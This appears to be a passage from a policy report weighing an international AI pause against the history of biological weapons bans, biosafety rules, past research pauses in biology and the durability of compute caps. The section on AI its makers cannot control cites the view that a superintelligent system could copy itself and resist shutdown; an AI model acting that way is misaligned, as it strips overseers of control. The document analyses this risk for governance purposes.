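Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons earlier that year, according to the State Department's guide to the documents, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. In October, National Security Council staff wrote in a summary of the findings that a small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but that nobody could reliably confine or predict the effects. It would take time to detect an attack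 and strike back, and more time for the disease to take hold. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably make biological ones redundant. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

The agents also decayed in storage. Replacing 16 tons of wheat rust, a fungus that destroys crops, cost $800,000 a year. Agents that disabled people without killing them seemed useful only for striking first at a poorly defended country that could not hit back. Every option that kept an offensive programme had political drawbacks and little or no military advantage. All the agencies except the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured keeping only defensive research.

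The US programme's record supports their low opinion of the weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes in Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues' *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* that the United States spent 27 years and about $700 million but built only a small arsenal of bombs and no missile that could deliver an agent. The programme's botulinum toxin stopped being toxic when scientists turned it into an aerosol.

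Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* gives a different account, in which secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a massive scale. Planners may have feared that poorer countries would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb" to counter the American nuclear arsenal. By renouncing biological weapons, Nixon misleadingly signaled that they were not worth the effort.

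The two accounts can be reconciled, because a weapon can kill a great many people and still add nothing to an arsenal that can already do so. The National Security Council staff thought that almost any industrial country could make biological agents, so the weapons offered more to weaker states than to the United States, which had good reason to want a world without them.

Public statements can also make a weapon more attractive. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley quotes a 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, the deputy head of al-Qaeda, wrote of biological weapons that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning how easy they were to make.

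Soviet leaders also had a nuclear arsenal, yet they expanded their biological programme. Having a substitute makes a weapon easier to give up, but does not guarantee that a state will do so. Leaders' beliefs about a weapon can influence that decision more than how well the weapon works. Soviet leaders had high hopes for genetic engineering, but according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, their scientists spent the programme's last 20 years trying and failing to develop engineered pathogens.

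Most governments came to agree with the Americans. The introduction to Bertherat and colleagues' collection cites a study of 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. It found that 23 had or probably had a programme, and that most of those had abandoned it by the time they joined the BWC.

### Where the stigma came from

People condemned poison as a weapon long before anyone could mass-produce anthrax. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 describes the use of poison gas in war as "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world". It also covers bacteriological weapons because Poland insisted on adding them (The Trench, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2025).

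Scholars disagree about the origin of this aversion. According to *Poison Weapons Taboo*, Michael Mandelbaum suggests that evolution favoured people who avoided toxic substances, while Richard Price thinks that rulers wanted to rule out a weapon they could not defend against. *The development of the norm against the use of poison* (2016) examines Western literature and campaigns against contaminated food and pollution, and concludes that the modern norm grew out of an older taboo against poison.

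Michelle Bentley, also writing in Bertherat and colleagues, argues that the taboo itself restrains governments. In her account, people find disease disgusting, reject anyone who uses it as a weapon, and treat biological weapons as an exceptional threat. She notes that analysts disagree about whether the weapons are useful. If they are, states must have another reason not to use them, and she concludes that this reason is the taboo.

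States might also hold back for fear of retaliation, or because their leaders wrongly think the weapons are useless. But the history of chemical weapons suggests that fear of retaliation in kind is not the whole explanation. The American Legion (2013) reports that in scores of wars, a country with chemical weapons did not use them against an enemy that had none.

Nixon's decisions are a better test because he ruled on several weapons at once and critics argued that the Geneva Protocol covered them all. This table combines the National Security Council staff's views with the president's orders in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*.

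| Weapon | What officials thought it was good for | What Nixon gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Very little | The weapons themselves; defensive research continued |
| Lethal chemical weapons | Deterring a chemical attack, or forcing the attacker to fight in masks and protective clothing too | First use, but not the weapons |
| Tear gas | Killing enemy troops in Vietnam with fewer American casualties | Nothing |

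Nixon gave up less when officials considered a weapon more useful. Many countries thought American forces were breaking the protocol by using tear gas alongside lethal weapons, but Nixon exempted tear gas and herbicides. His order also abolished the combined term "chemical and biological warfare", which Laird had disliked because it lumped two programmes together. Separating them made it easier to give up biological weapons and keep chemical ones.

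Stigma still had an effect, since it accounted for much of the political harm that officials weighed. Issues in Science and Technology suggests that criticism of American herbicide use in Vietnam also influenced Nixon. If so, renouncing biological weapons was a way to improve the country's reputation while giving up little. Toxins were a harder case, because living things produce them but the toxins themselves do not reproduce or spread from person to person. Nixon renounced them too in February 1970, partly to keep his first announcement credible.

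The stigma therefore seems to have been decisive when a weapon had little military value, but not when commanders wanted to keep it. Bentley recommends following the example of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Its supporters designed it to stigmatise the weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

AI in general does not disgust people the way biological weapons do, and people who use it at work or school are unlikely to start feeling that way. A narrower stigma might attach to machines that kill without human orders, or to superintelligence. Des Browne writes in RUSI that he and more than 800 other prominent figures signed a call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public consents.

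### Whether AI makes biological weapons more useful

If states gave up biological weapons mainly because the weapons were not very useful, AI could weaken the ban by making them more useful. James Lewis discusses this possibility in CEPA, writing after American researchers used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria such as *E. coli*. He accepts that AI makes it easier to design sophisticated weapons. But an attacker would still have to deliver them and could still infect its own side, so he thinks the reasons not to use them are unchanged. He would amend existing agreements such as the BWC before writing a new one for AI.

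Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees that biological weapons are hard to use, since sunlight and weather can ruin an attack. But she thinks the main difficulty is making them, which Lewis calls easy. When scientists synthesised the polio virus in 2002, they had to crush cells with exactly the right pressure, and some never learned to do it well. She doubts that a language model can teach this kind of skill.

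Their disagreement affects how worrying AI is. If the weapons are already easy to make, AI help with designing them makes little difference. If hands-on skill is the main barrier, an AI system that could teach it would make a large difference. AISI's reports of novices succeeding at difficult laboratory tasks with AI help therefore count against her reassurance more than against his.

Lewis is convincing about states with nuclear weapons, which would gain as little from biological ones as the United States would have in 1969. He is less convincing about the danger to the attacker, because AI might reduce it. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal, also writing in Bertherat and colleagues' collection, examine this danger for the worst case, a highly lethal virus engineered to cause a pandemic. A state that released the virus would probably infect its own citizens and leaders. Its rivals would know this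 and not believe a threat to use it, so the virus would be useless as a deterrent and would only expose the state to the risk of an accident. The rivals would have no reason to build one either.

The argument could fail if the state had a vaccine. Curran and Eyal consider one that protects 97 per cent of the population. In a country of 100 million, the remaining three million people might die, which most governments would consider far too many. A government that expected to lose a war of extermination might accept even that many deaths, and the weapon becomes more tempting as vaccines improve.

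AI is already speeding up vaccine research, so it could make a pandemic weapon more usable without making the virus any easier to control. An attacking state would still have to vaccinate nearly all of its own population in secret beforehand, and Curran and Eyal doubt that any state could.

The danger to the attacker has never much deterred people who want to kill as many as possible. Jaime Yassif and colleagues, in the same collection, therefore propose denying terrorist groups the materials and expertise, and trying to change the incentives of states. Payne (2010), in *The Illogic of the Biological Weapons Taboo*, similarly doubts the value of relying on states to respect a taboo when other groups may ignore it. Lewis's reassurance applies most strongly to governments, but AI help could matter most to groups that lack a government's scientists.

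### The argument that states will not give up AI

Opponents of a pause can argue from the history of biological weapons that states give up only the weapons they do not need. Advanced AI is valuable to armies and economies, and nothing else can do the same work, so on this argument states will not give it up.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, offer historical support for the first step. In their reading of the record, great powers have never clearly agreed to hold back a powerful weapon unless they had a "ready substitute" for it. Three treaties look like exceptions, and they explain each of them:

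- The BWC banned weapons that could harm the attacker, and nuclear weapons were a better substitute. British analysts wrote at the time that biological weapons had a "negligible additional deterrent effect" compared with the megaton bomb.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, where neither superpower had much use for them. It limited deployment and left development alone.
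- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that would not have changed the strategic balance. The United States withdrew once such defences began to look workable.

Many smaller countries have given up nuclear weapons under the NPT, which is a larger sacrifice than giving up biological weapons. But Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that these countries could rely on a great power for protection. Nobody could offer the United States or China a similar guarantee in exchange for giving up advanced AI.

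They leave open the possibility of limiting AI, but consider it too early to say whether the most feasible approach is to keep the technology within a small group of states, verify limits on everyone, or give one international body a monopoly.

### Possible counterexamples

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a difficult case for their claim. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to scrap many battleships, stop building most new ones for ten years, and limit later ones to 35,000 tons. Battleships were then the main measure of naval power, and admirals did not agree on a substitute.

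This treaty also resembles an AI pause more closely than the BWC does, because it stopped countries from building bigger ships and let them keep most of the ones they had. It had weaknesses that a pause might share. Navies turned to large cruisers, which the treaty restricted less, and Japan announced in 1934 that it would withdraw. The limits, which had been unusually easy to check, expired at the end of 1936.

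The American and Soviet treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of missiles that both armies valued, although longer-range missiles, ships and aircraft could hit many of the same targets. The five recognised nuclear states also stopped test explosions during the 1990s, which made it harder to develop new warheads. They still had tested designs and could study them with computer simulations.

These cases show that "ready substitute" is a loose term. Few weapons are the only way to do a job, so after states have signed a treaty, a historian can usually find a substitute for the banned weapon. The loose definition also helps supporters of a pause, since existing AI models would partly substitute for the better ones countries agreed not to build.

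The failed negotiation at Reykjavík in 1986 is more discouraging. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating their nuclear weapons, which Emery-Xu and colleagues cite as evidence that leaders have taken far-reaching limits seriously. But the talks broke down when Gorbachev insisted on confining research on space-based missile defence to the laboratory. Reagan refused because of what the technology might become, even though it did not yet work. Leaders may be similarly reluctant to limit AI systems that nobody has built.

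Governments will find it much harder to stop developing better AI if each new model brings another large military advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that once a country could survive a nuclear attack and strike back, an extra warhead was worth little. The United States and the Soviet Union could then agree to reduce their arsenals. If the military value of better AI levels off in the same way, governments could stop at that point without fearing a rival's small lead.

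### AI that its makers cannot control

Supporters of a pause can reply that the most dangerous AI would not be valuable to anyone, because a system that its makers cannot control resembles a pathogen that infects its own side. Browne similarly argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. He writes that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, whereas a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. If he is right, Curran and Eyal's reasoning about pandemic weapons also applies to superintelligent AI. A government could not safely use such a system against an enemy, and would have no military reason to match a rival that was building one.

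The reply works only if leaders believe that they probably couldn't control superintelligence. American officials in 1969 could draw on decades of weapons research, and everyone knew that diseases spread, but nobody has any experience of superintelligence. Browne recalls that some physicists working on the first atomic bomb worried that it would ignite the atmosphere. They went ahead with the test after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. There is no similar calculation for AI. Browne takes the scientists' warnings as a reason to prohibit superintelligence, but a leader who wants the technology may take the lack of proof as a reason to continue. Lewis's impression is that the Chinese government thinks it can manage the risks of AI without pausing development.

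A leader who thinks an AI system could probably be controlled might still decide not to build it if losing control would be bad enough. If a president considers losing control 20 times as bad as success would be good, building the system is worth the risk only if the chance of losing control is below about 5 per cent. If the president considers it only twice as bad, that threshold rises to about 33 per cent.

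The calculation also changes if the president expects a rival to build the system anyway. Holding back would then leave much of the danger in place and might give the rival a decisive advantage. Curran and Eyal stress that governments need to know their rivals also see the weapon as useless. With AI, each government would have to be confident that its rivals feared the technology too, and weren't just saying so to slow others down.

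Methods for controlling AI could have the same effect as vaccines. A government that trusted its own safety research might build a system it would not want any other country to build. Partial progress on control could therefore increase the danger by making leaders willing to take a risk they would otherwise have refused.

A state that wanted a biological weapon could choose anthrax, which rarely spreads from person to person, instead of a virus that could cause a pandemic. AI developers have no such clear choice, because the same research that makes a system more useful may also make it harder to control. This difference also weakens the comparison between AI and pathogens.

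The reply therefore applies only to AI systems above a certain capability level. Below that level, a system that finds software flaws or helps choose targets can be very useful to an army, even if it sometimes misbehaves. Governments have a strong incentive to get as close to the dangerous level as they can, and nobody knows where it is. Lewis doubts that anyone understands AI well enough to set lasting performance thresholds like the range and payload limits that governments use to control missile exports.

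A cautious pause would have to stop AI development well short of the dangerous level, so it would also forbid some systems that armies could have used and controlled. Giving those up would be a real military sacrifice, and the BWC is a poor precedent for that. The Washington Naval Treaty is a better one, but its limits lasted less than 15 years.

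## Research rules and past pauses in biology

The Washington Naval Treaty restricted governments, as the BWC does. Laboratory biologists deal mostly with domestic rules about how to handle microbes and which experiments funders will support. AI developers have copied some of these rules. Biologists have also halted civilian research several times, something the weapons treaties avoid.

### Biosafety levels and AI safety levels

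American laboratories that handle microbes use four biosafety levels, which come from a federal manual by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, and requires little more than a bench and a sink. Level 2 is for moderate hazards such as salmonella. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis bacteria, and requires a sealed-off room with air that flows inwards. Level 4 is for viruses like Ebola. Staff there wear suits with their own air supply or work through gloves in a closed cabinet.

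The manual is officially advisory, but funders expect grant holders to follow it. Federal law requires laboratories to register and accept inspections before they hold the most dangerous microbes.

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, set out AI safety levels "modeled loosely after" the biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards for models that have more dangerous abilities. Level 1 covered systems with no real potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program, and level 2 covered the chatbots of the time. Level 3 was for models that would make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks do, or that could act on their own to a limited extent. Anthropic planned to define the higher levels later.

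Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a conditional pause. The May 2025 version (Anthropic, 2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, so training would have to wait if the safeguards were not ready.

Outside bodies set biosafety rules, so a university cannot move its Ebola work to biosafety level 2 in order to publish before a rival. Anthropic wrote its own AI safety levels and has since revised them, without needing outside approval. Some revisions may well be improvements in such a new field, but a company under commercial pressure is a poor judge of its own exceptions. Some developers of biological AI models have signed a voluntary statement promising to test for dangerous capabilities. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) calls such promises necessary but insufficient, since society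 does not rely on scientists' voluntary agreements alone to contain live Ebola virus.

Biosafety levels also depend on experience with known organisms. Before a sample arrives, a safety officer can look up how the microbe spreads, how many laboratory workers it has infected and whether a treatment exists. An AI developer has to train a model before testing what it can do. Laboratories that receive an unknown sample start with extra precautions, and developers can do the same with a new model. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

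A biosafety level 4 laboratory never offers its viruses to the public, whereas an AI company makes money by letting millions of people use its models. Protecting a model's weights from theft resembles biosafety, but deciding what customers may do with the model is more like regulating medicines.

### Reviewing experiments before they start

Biosafety rules are mainly meant to prevent accidents. Separate rules govern dual-use research, which could be beneficial or harmful, based on whether an experiment could produce something dangerous or teach someone to make it. In 2001, for example, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals. The American government introduced reviews of dual-use research in 2012, covering seven types of experiment on 15 listed microbes and toxins, and expanded them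 in 2014, 2017 and 2024.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* replaced all of these rules in July 2026. Researchers who want federal money must now certify whether their project could make a biological agent more dangerous. If it could, a committee at their institution weighs the risks and benefits, and a single federal board then reviews the project, ideally within 90 days. The board may audit up to a quarter of the certifications for projects declared harmless. Violators can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

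The government will no longer fund research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily, if serious harm to society could follow. This wording covers well-meaning researchers, whom a ban based on purpose could miss. A similar rule for AI could forbid any training run with a substantial risk of producing an uncontrollable system, whatever the developer hoped to build.

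The drawback is that nobody can be sure what the rule covers. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks it could prove too loose or too strict, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of the 40 projects that officials had already suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology said the policy would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. An AI rule with this wording would probably cause worse disputes, since microbiologists can at least argue from data on past outbreaks.

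The policy also has two large gaps. It mostly exempts research done only on computers, including the design of new biological agents. And it only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar checks, because the government would need a new law to restrict their research.

### Javorsky's case for the biotechnology model

Javorsky wants AI regulators to learn from biotechnology as a whole. Drug companies have good reason to hurry, since patients are dying of incurable diseases, but she says they move only as fast as bans, regulations, ethics and professional norms allow. She argues that these limits also protect the industry from the kind of backlash that nuclear power suffered. When regulators weigh the risks of AI, she wants them to include the loss of benefits that such a backlash would cause.

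She does not say in her essay which rules to copy. Drug approval is the obvious candidate, since companies must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. They test it on small groups of people and then on larger ones, and the regulator can stop the trials. A similar rule for AI would put the burden of proof on the developer.

Drug companies resemble AI companies more closely than university laboratories do, because they spend their own money and compete for customers. A drug regulator has power over drug companies because it controls access to a large market. Swiss drug companies send their data to American officials because they want American customers, so no treaty is necessary.

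But drug regulators mostly control human trials and sales. A chemist can usually make a new molecule without their permission, and it will do little harm if it stays in the laboratory. An AI model could be dangerous before it goes on sale, if thieves copied its weights or its developer used it internally. A government could also train a model for its own use and never ask another country's permission to sell it.

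The history of drug regulation is also less encouraging than Javorsky suggests. In 1937 an untested medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and the following year Congress began to require evidence of safety. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, mostly in other countries, Congress also required evidence of effectiveness. The industry recovered from both disasters, so an early catastrophe does not always ruin a technology. But legislators acted only after people had died, and Javorsky hopes to avoid that with AI.

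Slowing AI could also delay new treatments. Javorsky has since responded to this objection in the Center for Humane Technology interview *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, arguing that companies use a false promise of cures to justify a dangerous race. If she is right, a pause on frontier models would set medicine back relatively little, provided that specialised biological models remained legal.

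### Six pauses since 1974

Scientists and governments have paused several kinds of biological research. In the table, "gain-of-function" research means experiments that give a microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. Mirror life is hypothetical life whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known organisms.

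| Pause | Who called it | What it covered | How long it lasted | Known defectors | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 11 American biologists | Two types of experiment that put new genes into bacteria | July 1974 to February 1975 | None | The Asilomar meeting, followed by federal guidelines |
| Bird flu | 39 flu researchers | Experiments to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals | January 2012 to January 2013 | None | New safety rules in several countries |
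| Gain-of-function research, first pause | US government | New federal funding for such work on flu, SARS and MERS viruses | October 2014 to December 2017 | None confirmed | Extra review of grants |
| Gain-of-function research, second pause | US government | Federal funding for such work on a wider range of microbes | From May 2025; still in force in September 2026 | None confirmed | A funding ban is due to replace it |
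| Heritable gene editing | Scientific bodies and many governments | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Since about 2015 | He Jiankui, 2018 | Still in force |
| Mirror life | 38 scientists, then several funders | Creating mirror organisms | Since December 2024 | None | Still in force |

By 1974 biologists had learned to insert DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg of Stanford had already postponed a plan to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. He and ten colleagues then asked scientists everywhere to hold off on only two kinds of experiment: those that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and those that would insert DNA from animal viruses.

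About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. NIH made these precautions conditions of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them over several years as the feared accidents did not happen.

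No violation of the pause is known, but the pause could not have stopped secret work, and the Soviet Union was then expanding its weapons programme to use genetic engineering. The later guidelines are known to have been violated in 1977, when a San Francisco team racing Harvard scientists to clone the insulin gene used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The guidelines also did not bind companies without federal funding, such as Genentech, a new company that was pursuing insulin too.

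The bird flu pause began after two teams altered the H5N1 virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, promised to stop such work for 60 days, then extended the pause to a year while governments discussed safety. Both teams published their results in the meantime, so the pause held back new experiments but did not keep existing findings from spreading. A pause on AI training would likewise leave published models in circulation.

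In 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on three groups of viruses. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reports that NIH lifted the pause after adding a review for risky grants. In 2016, while the pause was in force, NIH decided that it did not cover bat coronavirus experiments in Wuhan that NIH was funding through an American organisation. Critics have attacked that decision since the COVID-19 pandemic.

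President Trump ordered the second American pause in May 2025, and it was broader than the first. Four months later, the deadlines for a permanent policy had passed, and Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky research on viruses. The government released the policy in July 2026. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Cobb (2026) wrote in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that projects NIH had already flagged would stay suspended until agencies finished their guidance and review procedures.

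### Gene-edited babies

An international summit concluded in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. Many countries already prohibited the practice, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for it. Distillations' *The CRISPR Babies* (2025) recounts that He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, was revealed in 2018 to have edited the embryos of twin girls who had already been born. He served three years in prison for illegal medical practice, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. Several American scientists had known of his plans and did not make them public, which is a bad sign for any pause that relies on colleagues to report violations.

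Nobody rushed to copy him, partly because few couples need the procedure. Most people at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve parents who would pass a disease to every embryo. The technology was also unreliable. In one 2020 study, nearly nine in ten cells showed signs of edits in the wrong place. Clinics can safely test only a few cells of an embryo before a pregnancy, so they could miss such edits.

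Both conditions are changing. Newer methods make fewer errors, at least in cells that do not pass their DNA to children, and several startups have taken an interest. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that one of them, Origin Genomics, suggests reconsidering the ban. Some entrepreneurs think the real market is enhancement. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, the biologist Max Berry said that curing disease this way had little benefit and that nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies. It is doubtful that editing could deliver this, but far more than a dozen couples a year would want it.

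The restraint on embryo editing was easiest to keep when few people could or wanted to break it, and its supporters are now trying to renew it. After new research on editing embryos, Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, called for a temporary moratorium. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, want a moratorium of at least ten years.

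### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria do not exist, and scientists may need another 10 to 30 years to make them, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026). The fear is that they could spread through people, crops and wildlife because immune systems, antibiotics and natural predators would all fail to stop them. In December 2024 a group of scientists urged everyone not to create them, even as an experiment in a secure laboratory.

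The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some members of the group had worked towards mirror life themselves before changing their minds, and that several American funders have since refused to pay for it. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Nobody is known to be working on such a project now. The 2026 American policy bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but Huxiu reports that no government has passed a law against the research.

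The effort to prevent mirror life is the closest biological parallel to a ban on superintelligence. In both cases, people want to stop something before it exists because a single release could be catastrophic. People have also given up little so far by holding back on mirror life. *Biological risk from the mirror world* describes the work as a small field without much funding. Mirror molecules might make useful drugs because they last longer in the body, but drug companies can make them without making an organism that reproduces.

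Even on mirror life, scientists disagree about where research should stop. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes a debate in *Nature* over whether to restrict research on mirror molecules as well, because some could become parts of a living cell. Another proposal is to set points at which researchers must stop and think before continuing. A response in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, objects that this would guide honest scientists but do too little about people who want to cause a catastrophe.

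### Why some restraints lasted

The pauses that have ended were narrow, and the two that scientists ran themselves lasted a year or less. The people involved mostly knew one another, published in the same journals and relied on a few public funders. Each pause ended with rules that allowed most of the work to resume. These pauses are good evidence that a pause can provide time to write rules.

Past pauses in biology are much weaker evidence about a long pause than about a short one. Suppose 20 laboratories could carry out a forbidden experiment, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any year. The chance that all of them hold back for seven months is about 89 per cent. Over ten years it falls to about 13 per cent, even if the temptation never grows.

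Some restraints have still lasted for decades. Dozens of countries banned human cloning after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned baby. Cloning is risky, many people find it repugnant, and few would pay for it. The line is also clear, as it is with edited embryos, because a pregnancy has either begun or it hasn't. And the bans cover private clinics, which conditions on public grants do not.

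The limit on growing human embryos in laboratories lasted for a different reason. A British committee recommended in 1984 that researchers stop at 14 days, and many countries adopted the limit. It barely restricted their work because they could not keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 two teams came within a day or two of the limit, and in 2021 the main international society of stem cell researchers dropped its blanket ban on going further. A ban on superintelligence could likewise have broad support at first and lose much of it once somebody is close to building one.

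### Companies, funders and rivals in AI

When NIH stops a grant, a virologist usually has to stop work, because few other funders would pay for it. AI companies, by contrast, get their money from investors and customers. The American pauses on gain-of-function research did not apply to privately funded work, and the same exemption for AI would cover almost every frontier model. Chip suppliers have the most similar leverage, since most developers depend on them. But Nvidia and TSMC would lose their best customers if they withheld chips, whereas NIH gave up no profits when it withheld grants.

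AI companies also have more to lose from a pause than biologists did. A flu researcher who stopped for a year lost time and perhaps the chance to publish first, while an AI company would lose customers to any competitor that continued. He Jiankui's violation did not force other scientists to edit embryos, because they lost nothing by holding back. If one AI company broke a pause and released a much better model, the others would have a strong reason to follow, and their governments might encourage them.

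An open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development. Javorsky counts 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among its signatories. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and no leading developer stopped. Elon Musk signed but launched a competing company, xAI, the same year. Berg and his colleagues, by contrast, had asked other biologists to give up experiments that some members of their own group wanted to do.

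Supporters of an AI pause can reply that they want a law that would bind private companies, as the bans on cloning do. Frontier AI also has fewer developers than reproductive medicine has clinics, and a large data centre is harder to hide than an embryo laboratory. A company that would never stop alone might accept a law that also stopped its competitors. This reply is strong within one country, but Undark reports concern that embryo-editing companies could move to countries with weaker laws, and AI companies would have far more to gain from moving.

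A ban on mirror life would sacrifice little, because drug companies can sell mirror molecules without making a mirror cell. AI also lacks this separation, since each more capable model is a product in its own right and may also be a step towards one that nobody can control. A pause would therefore have to forbid products that people want to buy now.

The Asilomar pause could end after seven months because biologists had workable precautions, including bacteria that would die if they escaped. AI developers have no equally reliable way to contain a model much more capable than today's. If a pause had to last until they found one, nobody could predict its length. It would then resemble the restraint on gene-edited babies, which has lasted for more than a decade with very little commercial demand to end it.

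## How long a limit on AI training would hold

If a pause had to last until developers could contain much more capable models, its main rule would weaken while they worked on the problem. A cap on training compute limits the number of operations, but researchers keep finding ways to get more capability out of each one. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, then after t years a cap of C FLOP allows a model as capable as one that would have needed this much compute at the start:

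C × gᵗ

Suppose governments cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations, as Scher and colleagues propose, and a dangerous model would take 100 times as many (10²⁶) with today's methods. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a run at the cap will achieve as much after two years as a run 9 times larger does today, and after four years as much as one 81 times larger. It could produce the dangerous model after about 4.2 years. If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.5 each year instead, that would take about 11.4 years.

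Setting the cap ten times lower makes it last only about two years longer if methods improve threefold each year, and one year longer if they improve tenfold.

The 10²⁶ figure is an assumption, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), developers used 10 to 100 times more compute than 10²⁴ for frontier models in 2025. By the time a hundredfold margin ran out, a legal training run could therefore match the largest models of that year.

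Better chips make operations cheaper, though they do not weaken a cap counted in operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the same money buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. If methods also became three times as efficient each year, the cost of a given capability would fall almost fourfold annually, so more people could afford to break the rules.

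### Estimates of the yearly gain

The usual figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. It covered language models from 2012 to 2023 and only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3, based on the falling price of running models.

Several newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, February 2026) gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. It also reports a main estimate of 6× a year from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds gains of 16× to 60× a year among models from 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method, and projects about 20× for the following year.

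The lowest recent figures come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which found that the gain depends on the size of the training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises that result as 1.5 a year for small runs and 2.5 for the largest.

| Yearly gain (g) | Source | Life of a hundredfold margin |
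|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 11.4 years |
| 2.5 | Gundlach and colleagues, largest runs | 5.0 years |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues; *The Price of Progress* | 4.2 years |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 2.0 years |
| 20 | MIRI | 1.5 years |

The estimates differ so much partly because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, so researchers have to fit trends to a handful of models. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply that training becomes more than 200 million times as efficient each year.

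MIRI's figure also differs slightly from what a pause would depend on, because it tracks how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Developers who are catching up can save a lot of compute through distillation, which needs a stronger model to learn from. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's performance for 3 per cent of the compute. The highest estimates are therefore a better guide to how fast small developers catch up than to how fast a cap becomes less effective.

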